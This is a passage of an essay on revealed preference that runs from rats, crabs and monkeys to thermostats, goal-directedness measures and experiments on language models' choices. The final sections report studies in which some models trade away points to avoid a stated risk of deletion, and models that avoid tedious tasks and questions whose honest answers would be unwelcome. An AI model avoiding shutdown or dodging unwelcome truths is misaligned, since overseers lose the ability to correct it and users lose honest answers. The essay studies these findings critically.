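Another possibility is that a rat has two separate appetites and never compares the goods. Kearns discusses an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues in which rats chose between heroin and saccharin, an artificial sweetener. When each required one press, the rats chose saccharin on about 70 per cent of trials. When saccharin required 32 presses, they chose heroin on about 70 per cent of trials. The trial counts suggest that their preference reversed, while the share of presses made for saccharin rose from about 70 per cent to over 90 per cent. Neither share measures preference by itself, because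 saccharin required more presses in the second case.

When only one good was available, rats took about 14 doses of heroin at one press each, or about six servings of saccharin at 32 presses each. Heroin makes up 70 per cent of the combined total of 20, so the rats' separate demands for the two goods predict what they did when they had a choice. If separate demands always predicted choice, it would be hard to say that rats have preferences in the economist's sense, since a preference is a comparison. Kearns argues that separate demands predict choice much less well when goods are substitutes or complements. Those cases are therefore better evidence that something in the rat relates one good to the other.

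### Shocks, shells and smells

An animal may also put up with discomfort to get or keep something. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to those of others. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and they were less likely to leave shells of a preferred species. Most shocked crabs stayed, but when later offered a new shell, they were more likely to move in than crabs that had not been shocked. They also approached the new shell faster and inspected it for less time.

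These crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the quality of the shell, since a simple reflex would have driven them out of good and bad shells alike. The shock also had a lasting effect on how they treated other shells. In a related experiment, the shocks became gradually stronger, and crabs in preferred shells withstood stronger shocks before they left.

The two kinds of shell might have changed how strongly the crabs felt the shock. In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, Magee and Elwood (2016) varied the smell of the water instead. Crabs that could smell a predator were less likely to leave their shells, which would have exposed them. But a strong smell from a harmless animal also kept crabs in their shells, so they may have been responding partly to strong smells in general. Magee and Elwood conclude that the crabs' behaviour is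 not purely a reflex and is consistent with pain, but does not prove it.

The crab experiments support a weaker claim about preference than the rat experiments. They compare groups of crabs, so they show that a good shell makes a crab less likely to leave, but not how any one crab ranks its options. The mechanism could also be fairly simple, in which one signal drives the crab out, another keeps it in, and the stronger signal determines whether it leaves. To justify assigning a crab a utility function, researchers would have to test the same crab with many combinations of shell and shock, then use some of its choices to predict others.

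### Monkeys with money

Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, taught capuchin monkeys to buy food with aluminium discs. A monkey entered a small chamber with a budget of 12 discs. An experimenter stood on each side, holding out food in one hand and the other hand empty to receive a disc. The two experimenters switched places after every trade, so a monkey that favoured one of them had to follow that person from side to side.

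Three monkeys first divided their tokens between apple and another treat, either grapes or jelly. The experimenters then halved the price of apple by offering two pieces per token and cut the budgets to nine or ten tokens to compensate.

| Monkey | Share of tokens spent on apple, before | After | Pieces of apple, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL | 47% | 69% | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| NN | 42% | 64% | 5.0 | 12.8 |
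| AG | 51% | 50% | 6.1 | 9.0 |

All three monkeys satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. It rules out choices that imply a monkey ranks one combination above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. But the experiment had only two budgets, so it could not test chains of more than two choices. To satisfy the axiom, the monkeys only had to buy at least as much apple under the second budget as under the first.

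Chen and colleagues acknowledge that random choices could pass this test, so they also checked whether each monkey changed the share of tokens it spent on apple. FL and NN did, but AG did not. AG may have had preferences that made an even split the best choice at both prices, or may have ignored prices. A monkey that always went to the left would also have split its tokens evenly, because the experimenters kept switching sides. The researchers later dropped AG from the study because it became unresponsive, which makes inattention somewhat more plausible.

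### Bonuses, losses and delays

Chen and colleagues then tested whether capuchins are loss-averse, as people are according to prospect theory. Five monkeys bought only apple, and each experimenter might add a piece to the dish or take one away before handing over the apple. The monkeys repeated each experiment until their choices settled down, and the last column shows their choices after that.

| Experiment | First trader | Second trader | Trades with the first trader |
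|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shows one piece, gives one | shows two, gives one or two | 13% |
| 2 | shows one, gives one or two | shows two, gives one or two | 71% |
| 3 | shows one, gives one | shows two, gives one | 79% |

A trader who gave "one or two" pieces was equally likely to give either number. In the first experiment, the monkeys sensibly went to the trader who gave more on average. In the second, both traders gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the one whose second piece came as a bonus. The monkeys therefore seem to have judged what they received against what they had first seen, which economists call reference dependence.

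Loss aversion is a further claim. Let L be the force with which losing a piece puts a monkey off a trader, and G the attraction of gaining one. In the second experiment, the difference between the traders is ½L + ½G, because one offers an even chance of a loss and the other an even chance of a gain. In the third it is L, because the second trader always takes a piece away. The monkeys favoured the first trader more strongly in the third experiment, which suggests that

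L > ½L + ½G

and hence that L is larger than G, as loss aversion requires.

This argument rests on the difference between 71 and 79 per cent. The difference was statistically significant for the five monkeys together, but not at the usual 5 per cent level for any of them alone. All the monkeys did the third experiment after the second, so they had already had many sessions to get used to choosing the trader who showed one piece.

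Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) carried out three experiments with monkeys and humans, and attribute the capuchins' choices to delay instead of loss aversion. Removing a piece of apple takes time, and in the third capuchin experiment the second trader did this on every trade, while the first could hand over the dish at once. A monkey that disliked waiting would also choose the first trader. Delay is a less obvious explanation for the second experiment, where both traders changed the contents of the dish on about half the trades. But if waiting accounts for even part of the 79 per cent, comparing the two experiments no longer shows that losses count for more than gains. The evidence for reference dependence therefore seems stronger than the evidence for loss aversion.

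Chen and colleagues suggested that loss aversion may be innate, because the monkeys had never traded before. In *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008) examined whether capuchins also show the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay for it, as the students with coffee mugs did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkey Business*, monkeys that had one food were reluctant to trade it for another, and the researchers designed four experiments to rule out other explanations.

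Both sides in the dispute over delay can agree that the monkeys had preferences, but they describe the options differently. Chen and colleagues describe a choice between a piece of apple and a piece of apple with a loss, while Silberberg and colleagues describe a choice between apple now and apple slightly later. Erna's last apple raised the same problem, but we could ask her about it. Experimenters can't ask monkeys, so they have to change one feature at a time, for example by making both traders wait equally long.

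### What the three accounts can take from this

Guala's account fits these experiments most easily. By changing prices and budgets, experimenters explore the tracks of a disposition, and rats and capuchins clearly respond to price changes. On Guala's undemanding test, the crabs probably have preferences too, and we don't need to settle whether they feel pain. A more cautious version of his account would require behaviour on one track to predict behaviour on another. The crabs meet this requirement fairly well, since the shells they generally prefer are also the ones they hold on to under shock.

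Ross could say that a utility function captures a real pattern in these animals' purchases. Rachlin, Green and colleagues come close to this view in *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, where they describe demand theory as less a psychological theory than a definition of psychological utility. But one result fits poorly with Ross's rule that an agent's preferences cannot change. Kagel and Battalio changed the price of root beer for a rat, adjusted its budget to compensate, and later restored the original price and budget. The rat's root beer consumption moved back towards its old level but did not reach it, perhaps because the rat had formed a habit in the meantime. As with Tony's slowly rising price limit, it seems more reasonable to say that the same agent's preferences had shifted a little.

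Functionalists need evidence that belief and preference are separate states, and *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities* (van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher, 2015) provides some. Rats poked their noses into holes to get chocolate or vanilla soymilk, usually with a budget of 160 pokes. When both flavours required four pokes, the rats chose chocolate about 83 per cent of the time. When chocolate required five pokes and vanilla three, this fell to 61 per cent with the usual budget and 70 per cent with a budget increased to compensate for the change.

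From about the 28th choice in a session, well before either budget ran out, the rats chose chocolate significantly more often when they had the larger budget, although the prices were the same. The rats could learn the size of a budget only from previous days, so they seem to have carried over some information about how many pokes they would have. That information affected their choices much as a belief would. But the analysis included only six rats and does not show how they stored the information.

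Kearns reports a less encouraging test. If a rat expects to get saccharin freely after the session, it should use more of its limited choices on cocaine, and rats did so. But when they could get cocaine after the session, they took more of it during the session rather than less, possibly because they had learned to associate the taste of saccharin with the cocaine that followed and had come to dislike it. This makes the first result harder to interpret, since the rats may have planned ahead or may just have wanted saccharin less because they regularly had plenty of it.

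### What needs and a body add to the evidence

Economists can use physiology to learn about animals' preferences without relying on their choices. A rat needs both food and water, and extra food is little use to it if it is thirsty, so we should expect rats to keep buying both, whatever the prices. Green and Rachlin, in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, found that rats were least willing to substitute one good for another when the goods were food and water, and most willing when both levers delivered electrical stimulation to the brain.

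Baboons behaved similarly when experimenters varied their income. In a study by Elsmore and colleagues that Kearns describes, baboons could choose between food and heroin every two minutes, and took each about 80 times a day. When the experimenters made them wait up to 12 minutes between choices, the baboons gave up most of the heroin but only a little of the food. We could have guessed this from what baboons need to survive. Lewis's principle of charity is easier to apply to a hungry baboon than to a hiring committee, because we already know something about what a hungry animal wants.

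Needs can also help us recognise when choices have gone wrong. When Kagel and Battalio sharply changed the relative prices of food and water, some hungry and thirsty rats failed to spend their whole budget and lost a dangerous amount of weight. Their weight loss makes it more likely that the new prices had disrupted their behaviour, though an economist who looked only at their choices might conclude that they had come to prefer rest to food. Economists had no comparable evidence about the insurance buyers.

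Animals can prefer things they do not need. The capuchins traded for treats even though they had plenty of food outside the experiments, and rats work for saccharin, which contains no calories.

Experiments with real goods have the further advantage that the animal consumes what it buys. A rat that spends its presses on root beer gets less Collins mix, and it may want less root beer later in the session because it has had enough. Kagel and Battalio consider the lack of meaningful outcomes a serious fault in earlier experiments on preference. Their own animals lived with the goods and prices for long periods, so the animals' choices had consequences for them.

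It also helps that a rat has the same body in every session. The soymilk experiment lasted for 70 daily sessions, so the researchers could compare each rat's choices at different prices. If they had given each budget to a different rat, they could not have tested the weak axiom, because two consistent rats with different tastes can together produce choices that break it. By contrast, we had to decide whether the hiring committee was still the same chooser after member 1 withdrew.

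## Thermostats, simulated agents and the minimum for having a preference

Guala, the functionalists and Ross all ascribe preferences without requiring a human mind. If crabs and starfish can have preferences, a critic may suspect that almost anything would pass these accounts' tests. The usual example is the thermostat. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that the thermostat shows the limits of defining agency by behaviour, because most people would not want to call it a true agent.

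### What a thermostat wants

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) accepts that we can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. We then predict that it will turn off the boiler when it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. We can make the same prediction from the wiring. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks the circuit at a temperature set by the dial. An engineer who knows this gains almost nothing from talk of beliefs and wants. Someone who has never seen the inside gains a little, because she can predict that the boiler will run longer if she leaves a window open.

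Dennett does not accept every description of this kind. He rejects, for example, the description of a lectern as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

The thermostat's beliefs are hardly about heat, since the same control could regulate the water in a tank if attached to different equipment. Dennett imagines improving it with an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, and its beliefs become more definite. He finds "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world. On his view, a person differs from a thermostat only in degree, but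 the difference is so great that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding how a person works.

Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to an air conditioner. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat starts the air conditioner, the room gets colder still, and the air conditioner stays on. Someone who wanted to be warm would switch it off. We can predict what happens from the wiring but not from the supposed desire, which seems a better reason to deny the thermostat a preference than its simplicity. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a related reason, the "unity condition". A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, whereas an animal looks for food in many ways, and no single mechanism explains all of them and nothing else.

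Guala's test excludes the ordinary thermostat because it responds to information but not to costs. It turns on the heating whatever the price of gas. A newer model might heat a room to 21 degrees when electricity is cheap and to 19 when it is expensive. An economist could plot this thermostat's demand for warmth, and Guala would probably have to grant that it has a preference, even if its program were one line long. That seems tolerable, but ascribing the preference would add nothing to what someone who had read the program already knew.

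The old thermostat does surprisingly well on the functionalists' test. The strip varies with the temperature, the dial sets the target, we can change either without the other, and the two together control the boiler. But nothing in the thermostat represents what the boiler does, which is why it keeps the air conditioner running. Its one "belief" also affects only one action, while Erna's belief about rain affected many bets.

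In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives a functionalist's reply to Dennett. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive. On this view, we should regard a system as making choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical account does. The thermostat fails this test. List argues that a chess computer fails too, because we can describe it as a rule that leads from each position to the next. The chess computer is a less convincing case, because it would be hard to state the rule without mentioning what the program is trying to achieve. List acknowledges this difficulty in a note.

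### Five turns in a maze

All these verdicts depend on whether a goal or a mechanism predicts behaviour better, which we can calculate in simple cases. Suppose a system comes to a fork in a maze five times. We put the goal on the left or the right at random before each trial, and the system turns towards it every time. A model in which the system seeks the goal and turns towards it with probability 0.9 gives these five turns a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a model in which it turns left or right with equal probability gives them ½⁵, or 1/32. If we thought the two models equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 19 to 1 in favour of the goal-seeking model.

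In a third model, the system turns left out of habit with probability 0.9. The middle column shows the probabilities if the goal was on the left, right, right, left and right, and the last column shows them if it was on the left every time.

| Model | Goal moved at random | Goal always on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the goal | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Turns left | 0.0008 | 0.59 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.03 | 0.03 |

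When the goal never moves, a model in which the system follows a habit predicts its behaviour as well as a model in which it pursues the goal. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, but if we moved the goal to the right once, the system's next turn would favour one of them by 9 to 1.

Moving the goal does not rule out every mechanism. If a lamp marks the goal, a system that turns towards light will also find the goal every time. To rule out this mechanism, we would have to separate the lamp from the goal, or block the direct route so that the system had to turn away from the goal to reach it.

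### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this comparison into a general method. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, with some error rate. The method averages the predictions of many possible devices and, separately, those of many possible agents. It gives the two groups equal odds at the start and updates the odds as the system moves.

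They tested it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals. The possible devices could respond only to their last move and what was in the square ahead, but this still allows about 280 trillion different rules.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
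| Went straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon it led to was harder to reach. The method classified the random walk as a device only because it allows only two descriptions, and both fitted the walk badly.

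In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, a device explained the path far better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent won overwhelmingly. So the verdict on the same path depended on which agents they considered. (Their more generous version also allows one agent to change its preferences, which Ross's rule does not.)

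Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which devices it is compared with. None of the devices could react to a distant balloon, so the comparison excluded anything like the lamp-follower. With no limit on devices, one could write a device that contains a complete planning program and acts exactly as an agent would. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising each description for the computing time it needs. But they point out that if agents' planning is exempt, everything may look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on agents to compensate. It is hard to see how anyone could set these penalties neutrally.

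The method does at least explain why we might describe a mechanical system in terms of goals. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the room near the set temperature". They contrast it with the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without looking ahead, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

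### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by giving it a goal than by guessing at random. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let cheese be worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese −1. A mouse with this goal goes towards the cheese with probability

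e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. The best prediction sets β at ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives 0.8. The mouse's score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to its actual moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling the value of cheese doesn't change the score, because β halves. The score shouldn't change, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

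This measure compares the goal only with chance, not with the best available mechanism. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 if the cheese moves at random, but the maximum of 0.69 if the cheese is always on the left. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change.

They also found that the goal with the best score need not be the one a designer had in mind. In a small simulated world with a cliff, they widened the target from one square to as many as four and calculated the best behaviour each time. The score for the designer's goal fell as the target grew, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But when they let the method search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the simulated agent always went to the nearest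 target squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

If the search may consider any goal, then any system that behaves in a fixed way, like the lectern, gets the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals that concern the outcome, such as getting the cheese, rather than the action itself. They therefore treat a score as evidence relative to the chosen variables, and a low score may mean only that the investigator chose the wrong ones.

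### Which cheese?

A mouse running through a maze may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every move is optimal, so even a random walk looks like the pursuit of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from such problems, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends partly on where we draw the boundary between it and its surroundings.

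They are right that a score has no meaning until somebody has specified the goals, the rival mechanisms and the boundary. But once she has, she can't choose the result, just as nobody could choose whether a short rule would fit Tony's dinners. Experiments can also partly answer the question of which cheese the mouse wants. We could offer it a different cheese, or feed it first. Such tests will never separate all the possible goals, but economists have the same difficulty with Erna and the last apple.

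Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran such tests on 108 simulated agents that they had trained to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours and shapes the agent had never encountered. They gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices from the difference between the two objects' scores. Scores estimated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

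The training did not require the agents to be so consistent when they met new pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which suggests that an agent trained to find red crosses had learned mainly to find crosses. Brown and Young also found that an agent trained on one object and then another kept some attraction to the first. I would not expect to find any of this in a record of the original training runs, since each maze had only one object worth reaching.

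### Looking for the state that does the work

A standard test for separating habits from goals is to remove the value of an outcome, for example by feeding monkeys peanuts until they are full. A goal-directed action then stops, while a habit continues. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for AI agents, in which the experimenter sets the reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. But an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, and it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which one it is using.

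*EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to train language models that act as agents, keeping the situation fixed and changing the goal. At the checkout page of an online shop, an agent should place the order if its goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if its goal is to change the selection. An agent that has learned only what usually comes next on a checkout page will get one of these wrong. Training on such contrasts improved the agents' performance in unfamiliar environments, as we would expect if ordinary training had left them relying partly on what usually comes next.

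Functionalists care about flexible behaviour because it is evidence of separate internal states. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives this some mathematical support. If an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can recover a model of how its environment works from its choices. The main theorem guarantees nothing useful about agents whose goals are only one step away, and a thermostat is at best an agent of that kind. The theorem also does not identify the part of the agent that contains the model, so it does not give functionalists a minimum for having beliefs.

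Researchers can look for that part directly, with mixed results so far. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program could not tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. They attribute this to multiple realisability, meaning that many different settings can serve the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect one recognisable "cheese" setting in every system, but a particular system's activity while it works may still be informative.

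Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one language model's behaviour and internal activity as it navigated grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. But when two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

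Arghal and colleagues could also decode a blurred map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including roughly where the goal was. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. These moves resemble Tony's trip to Bella Napoli, which made sense given his false belief that Vesuvio was closed. But some wrong moves would fit a blurred map by chance, and the real grid predicted all the model's moves, taken together, slightly better than the decoded map did.

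Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by altering its internal activity, much as other researchers had stimulated monkeys' neurons. The model's choices changed only when they intervened in every layer of the network at once. They have therefore found activity that carries information about the goal, but not yet a particular state that plays the role of a belief about where the goal is.

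## Twenty language models choosing between tasks

The language model that navigated grids got its goal from its prompt. It is harder to find out what a model chooses when nobody has given it a goal. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out in *AI Revealed Preferences*, using twenty models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, much as Guala does, and take no position on whether the models experience anything.

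Most earlier studies had only asked models which of two things they would prefer. Wang and colleagues wanted the choice to have consequences, so each model had to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then start on that task.

### Temperatures, questions and office work

One experiment tested whether models avoid tedious work. Each trial offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically). Three were creative (writing crossword clues and inventing metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). A model might pick the shorter version to write less, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed similar amounts of text. If a model chose the shorter list of temperatures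 80 per cent of the time but the shorter list of clues only 50 per cent of the time, the 30-point gap would measure its aversion to tedium.

Another experiment used 200 questions in ten categories. Of these, 180 came from Quora, where people had asked for explanations, product recommendations, relationship advice and so on. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. The researchers let the models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would elicit similar texts. Each model was given 900 pairs of questions from different categories, and chose one question from each pair to answer.

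The last experiment used 180 work assignments from GDPval, a collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. For each of 720 pairs of assignments from different sectors of the economy, every model chose one and began work on it. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens (about 200 words) without telling the models in advance.

### Scores for tasks

Wang and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a number and predicts choices from the difference between two numbers. They report the scores on the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. If one task scores d points more than another, a model should choose it with probability

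1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is 50 per cent with a gap of 0, 76 per cent with a gap of 200, and 97 per cent with a gap of 600.

Many models also favour the option in a particular position, either first or second. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order and estimated a bonus for the first position along with the scores. If a model rates one task 100 points above another and adds 200 points to whichever comes first, it will choose the higher-rated task 85 per cent of the time when that task comes first, but only 36 per cent of the time when it comes second. Some of the estimated bonuses were much larger. Llama 3.3 70B added 964 points to the first of two work assignments, so it would choose the first more than 99 per cent of the time if it rated them equally.

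### What the models chose

The models usually preferred the shorter version more strongly when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and general capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that answered without reasoning. The second correlation could be due to chance.

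Nearly every model ranked leisure questions highest, often by hundreds of points, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked near the bottom for all twenty. The models' choices varied more for office work, but they tended to favour professional, scientific and technical assignments and to avoid real estate.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how particular features of a question affected its score, holding other labelled features constant. The last column expresses each effect as the chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question with little or none of it.

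| Feature of the question | Effect on score | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer could well cause harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", because a model that avoids such a question can't disappoint anyone with the answer. That name goes beyond the evidence, since these questions may also be harder to answer well in ways that the labels do not capture. Each model also labelled the questions itself, and may have been more likely to label a question as having an unwelcome answer if it tended to avoid that question. The models still avoided these questions when the researchers used the majority's labels, so the avoidance seems real, though its cause is unclear.

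The scores are only relative, so a model that ranks real estate last might still choose it over doing nothing. Anthropic addressed this in the system card for Claude 4 (the report a developer publishes with a new model) by including an option to opt out and setting its score at 0. A negative score then means that the model would rather opt out. *do llms have stable preferences*, a forum post, does the same in an independent test. Wang and colleagues note that the task preferences in Anthropic's cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover only five features of tasks, such as difficulty and urgency, and only Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the model welfare assessment of the November 2026 card.

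### Cycles and the first answer on the list

More capable models had more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues counted how often a model's choices among three questions formed a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The correlation between capability and the frequency of these cycles was −0.67.

Some of these cycles may result only from the order in which the questions appear. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choice from each pair is effectively random too. As with Erna's dessert options, two of the eight possible results are circular, so the model will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A weaker model could therefore seem to have inconsistent preferences between questions when it is only choosing by position.

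When Wang and colleagues removed the six models with the strongest position habits, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. When they compared only the models' rank order, it was −0.43, which could be due to chance. For office work, removing seven models left a correlation of −0.25, which chance could easily produce. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair if we want to know whether a trader could exploit the model, but the filtered results are more relevant to whether more capable models have more settled preferences between kinds of work. The filtered evidence from office work is weak.

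### Asking about kayaks and presidents

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had already found fewer cycles in larger models, but they measured stated preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would look like indifference. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

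They fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both σs are 0.5, the model chooses x about 92 per cent of the time. If both σs are 2, it does so only 64 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry scores work in much the same way, but don't allow a model to be surer about some outcomes than others.

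The fitted utilities included some that no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The choices were hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues object that people's stated preferences often differ from what they do.

It is less clear that the two methods measure different things in a language model. In the office experiment, the model is told that it will be assigned one of two tasks and is asked which it would prefer. The first line of its reply is therefore also a stated preference, and a model that does not reason beforehand writes that line before doing any of the work. Wang and colleagues could have checked whether having to do the work affected the choice by letting the same models choose between the same tasks without doing them, but they did not.

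Other evidence suggests that what models say can differ from what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers to questions and uses these estimates to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, where no planning is needed. The predictions differed from the models' actual choices, most consistently in how much money the models kept for themselves.

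### What a choice costs a model

Economists often pay participants according to their choices, to give them a reason to choose what they really prefer. Wang and colleagues regard having to do the chosen task as the equivalent for a model. This is a better test than asking about kayaks, because the choice determines what the model does next. But every trial was separate, so a model that answered one question had the same resources for the next, whereas a rat that used a press on root beer had one fewer for Collins mix.

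A model can pass Guala's test without suffering, because the test requires only that its choices respond to costs. No trial in these experiments offered a choice between a short tedious task and a long creative one, so we cannot tell how much extra writing a model would accept to avoid sorting words. If a model chose a leisure question when both tasks needed 200 words, but switched to the other task when the leisure question needed 2,000, an economist could begin to plot its demand for leisure questions.

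Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, did vary a penalty, though an imaginary one. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. Choosing 3 would also bring a penalty for the model, such as a risk of deletion or a cut in its computing power, with a severity set on a scale from 0 to 10. In one version, choosing 2 earned free time instead. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) introduced the game, with pain as the penalty.

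Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the risk of deletion reached about 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at the slightest risk of deletion but ignored most other threats. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence as coherent trade-offs and found no trade-off at all in 26.

Mikaelson and colleagues counted a model's choices as coherent only if they moved in one direction across all eleven levels. This standard was strict because, with 50 trials at each level, random variation would often cause a small reversal even in a model with a clear trade-off. GPT-4o, for example, changed its choices drastically as the threatened restrictions on its capabilities grew, but they classed this as weak because the change was not smooth. A model that always took three points may have been following the instruction to maximise points, so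 its choices are little evidence of what it would do without that instruction.

A model might also avoid deletion only because a deleted model cannot earn more points. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the round was the last, which should have removed that motive. The models' choices did not change as this explanation predicts.

Trade-offs between risk and return are much more regular. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with stated average returns and standard deviations (a measure of how much returns vary). They described each model's choices with the utility function

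V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β varied nearly fourfold. Suppose a safe fund returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The model with the lowest β, Qwen 3 8B at 0.0031, values the funds at about 5.6 and 8.8 and should choose the risky one. Ministral 3 8B, at 0.0114, values them at about 4.4 and 0.1 and should choose the safe one. Someone who let a model invest for her would get a different portfolio depending on which company's model she used.

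The models never chose an investment with a lower return and a higher risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles. But when Buchanan and Foster offered two identical investments, most models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly they preferred one of those two to the other.

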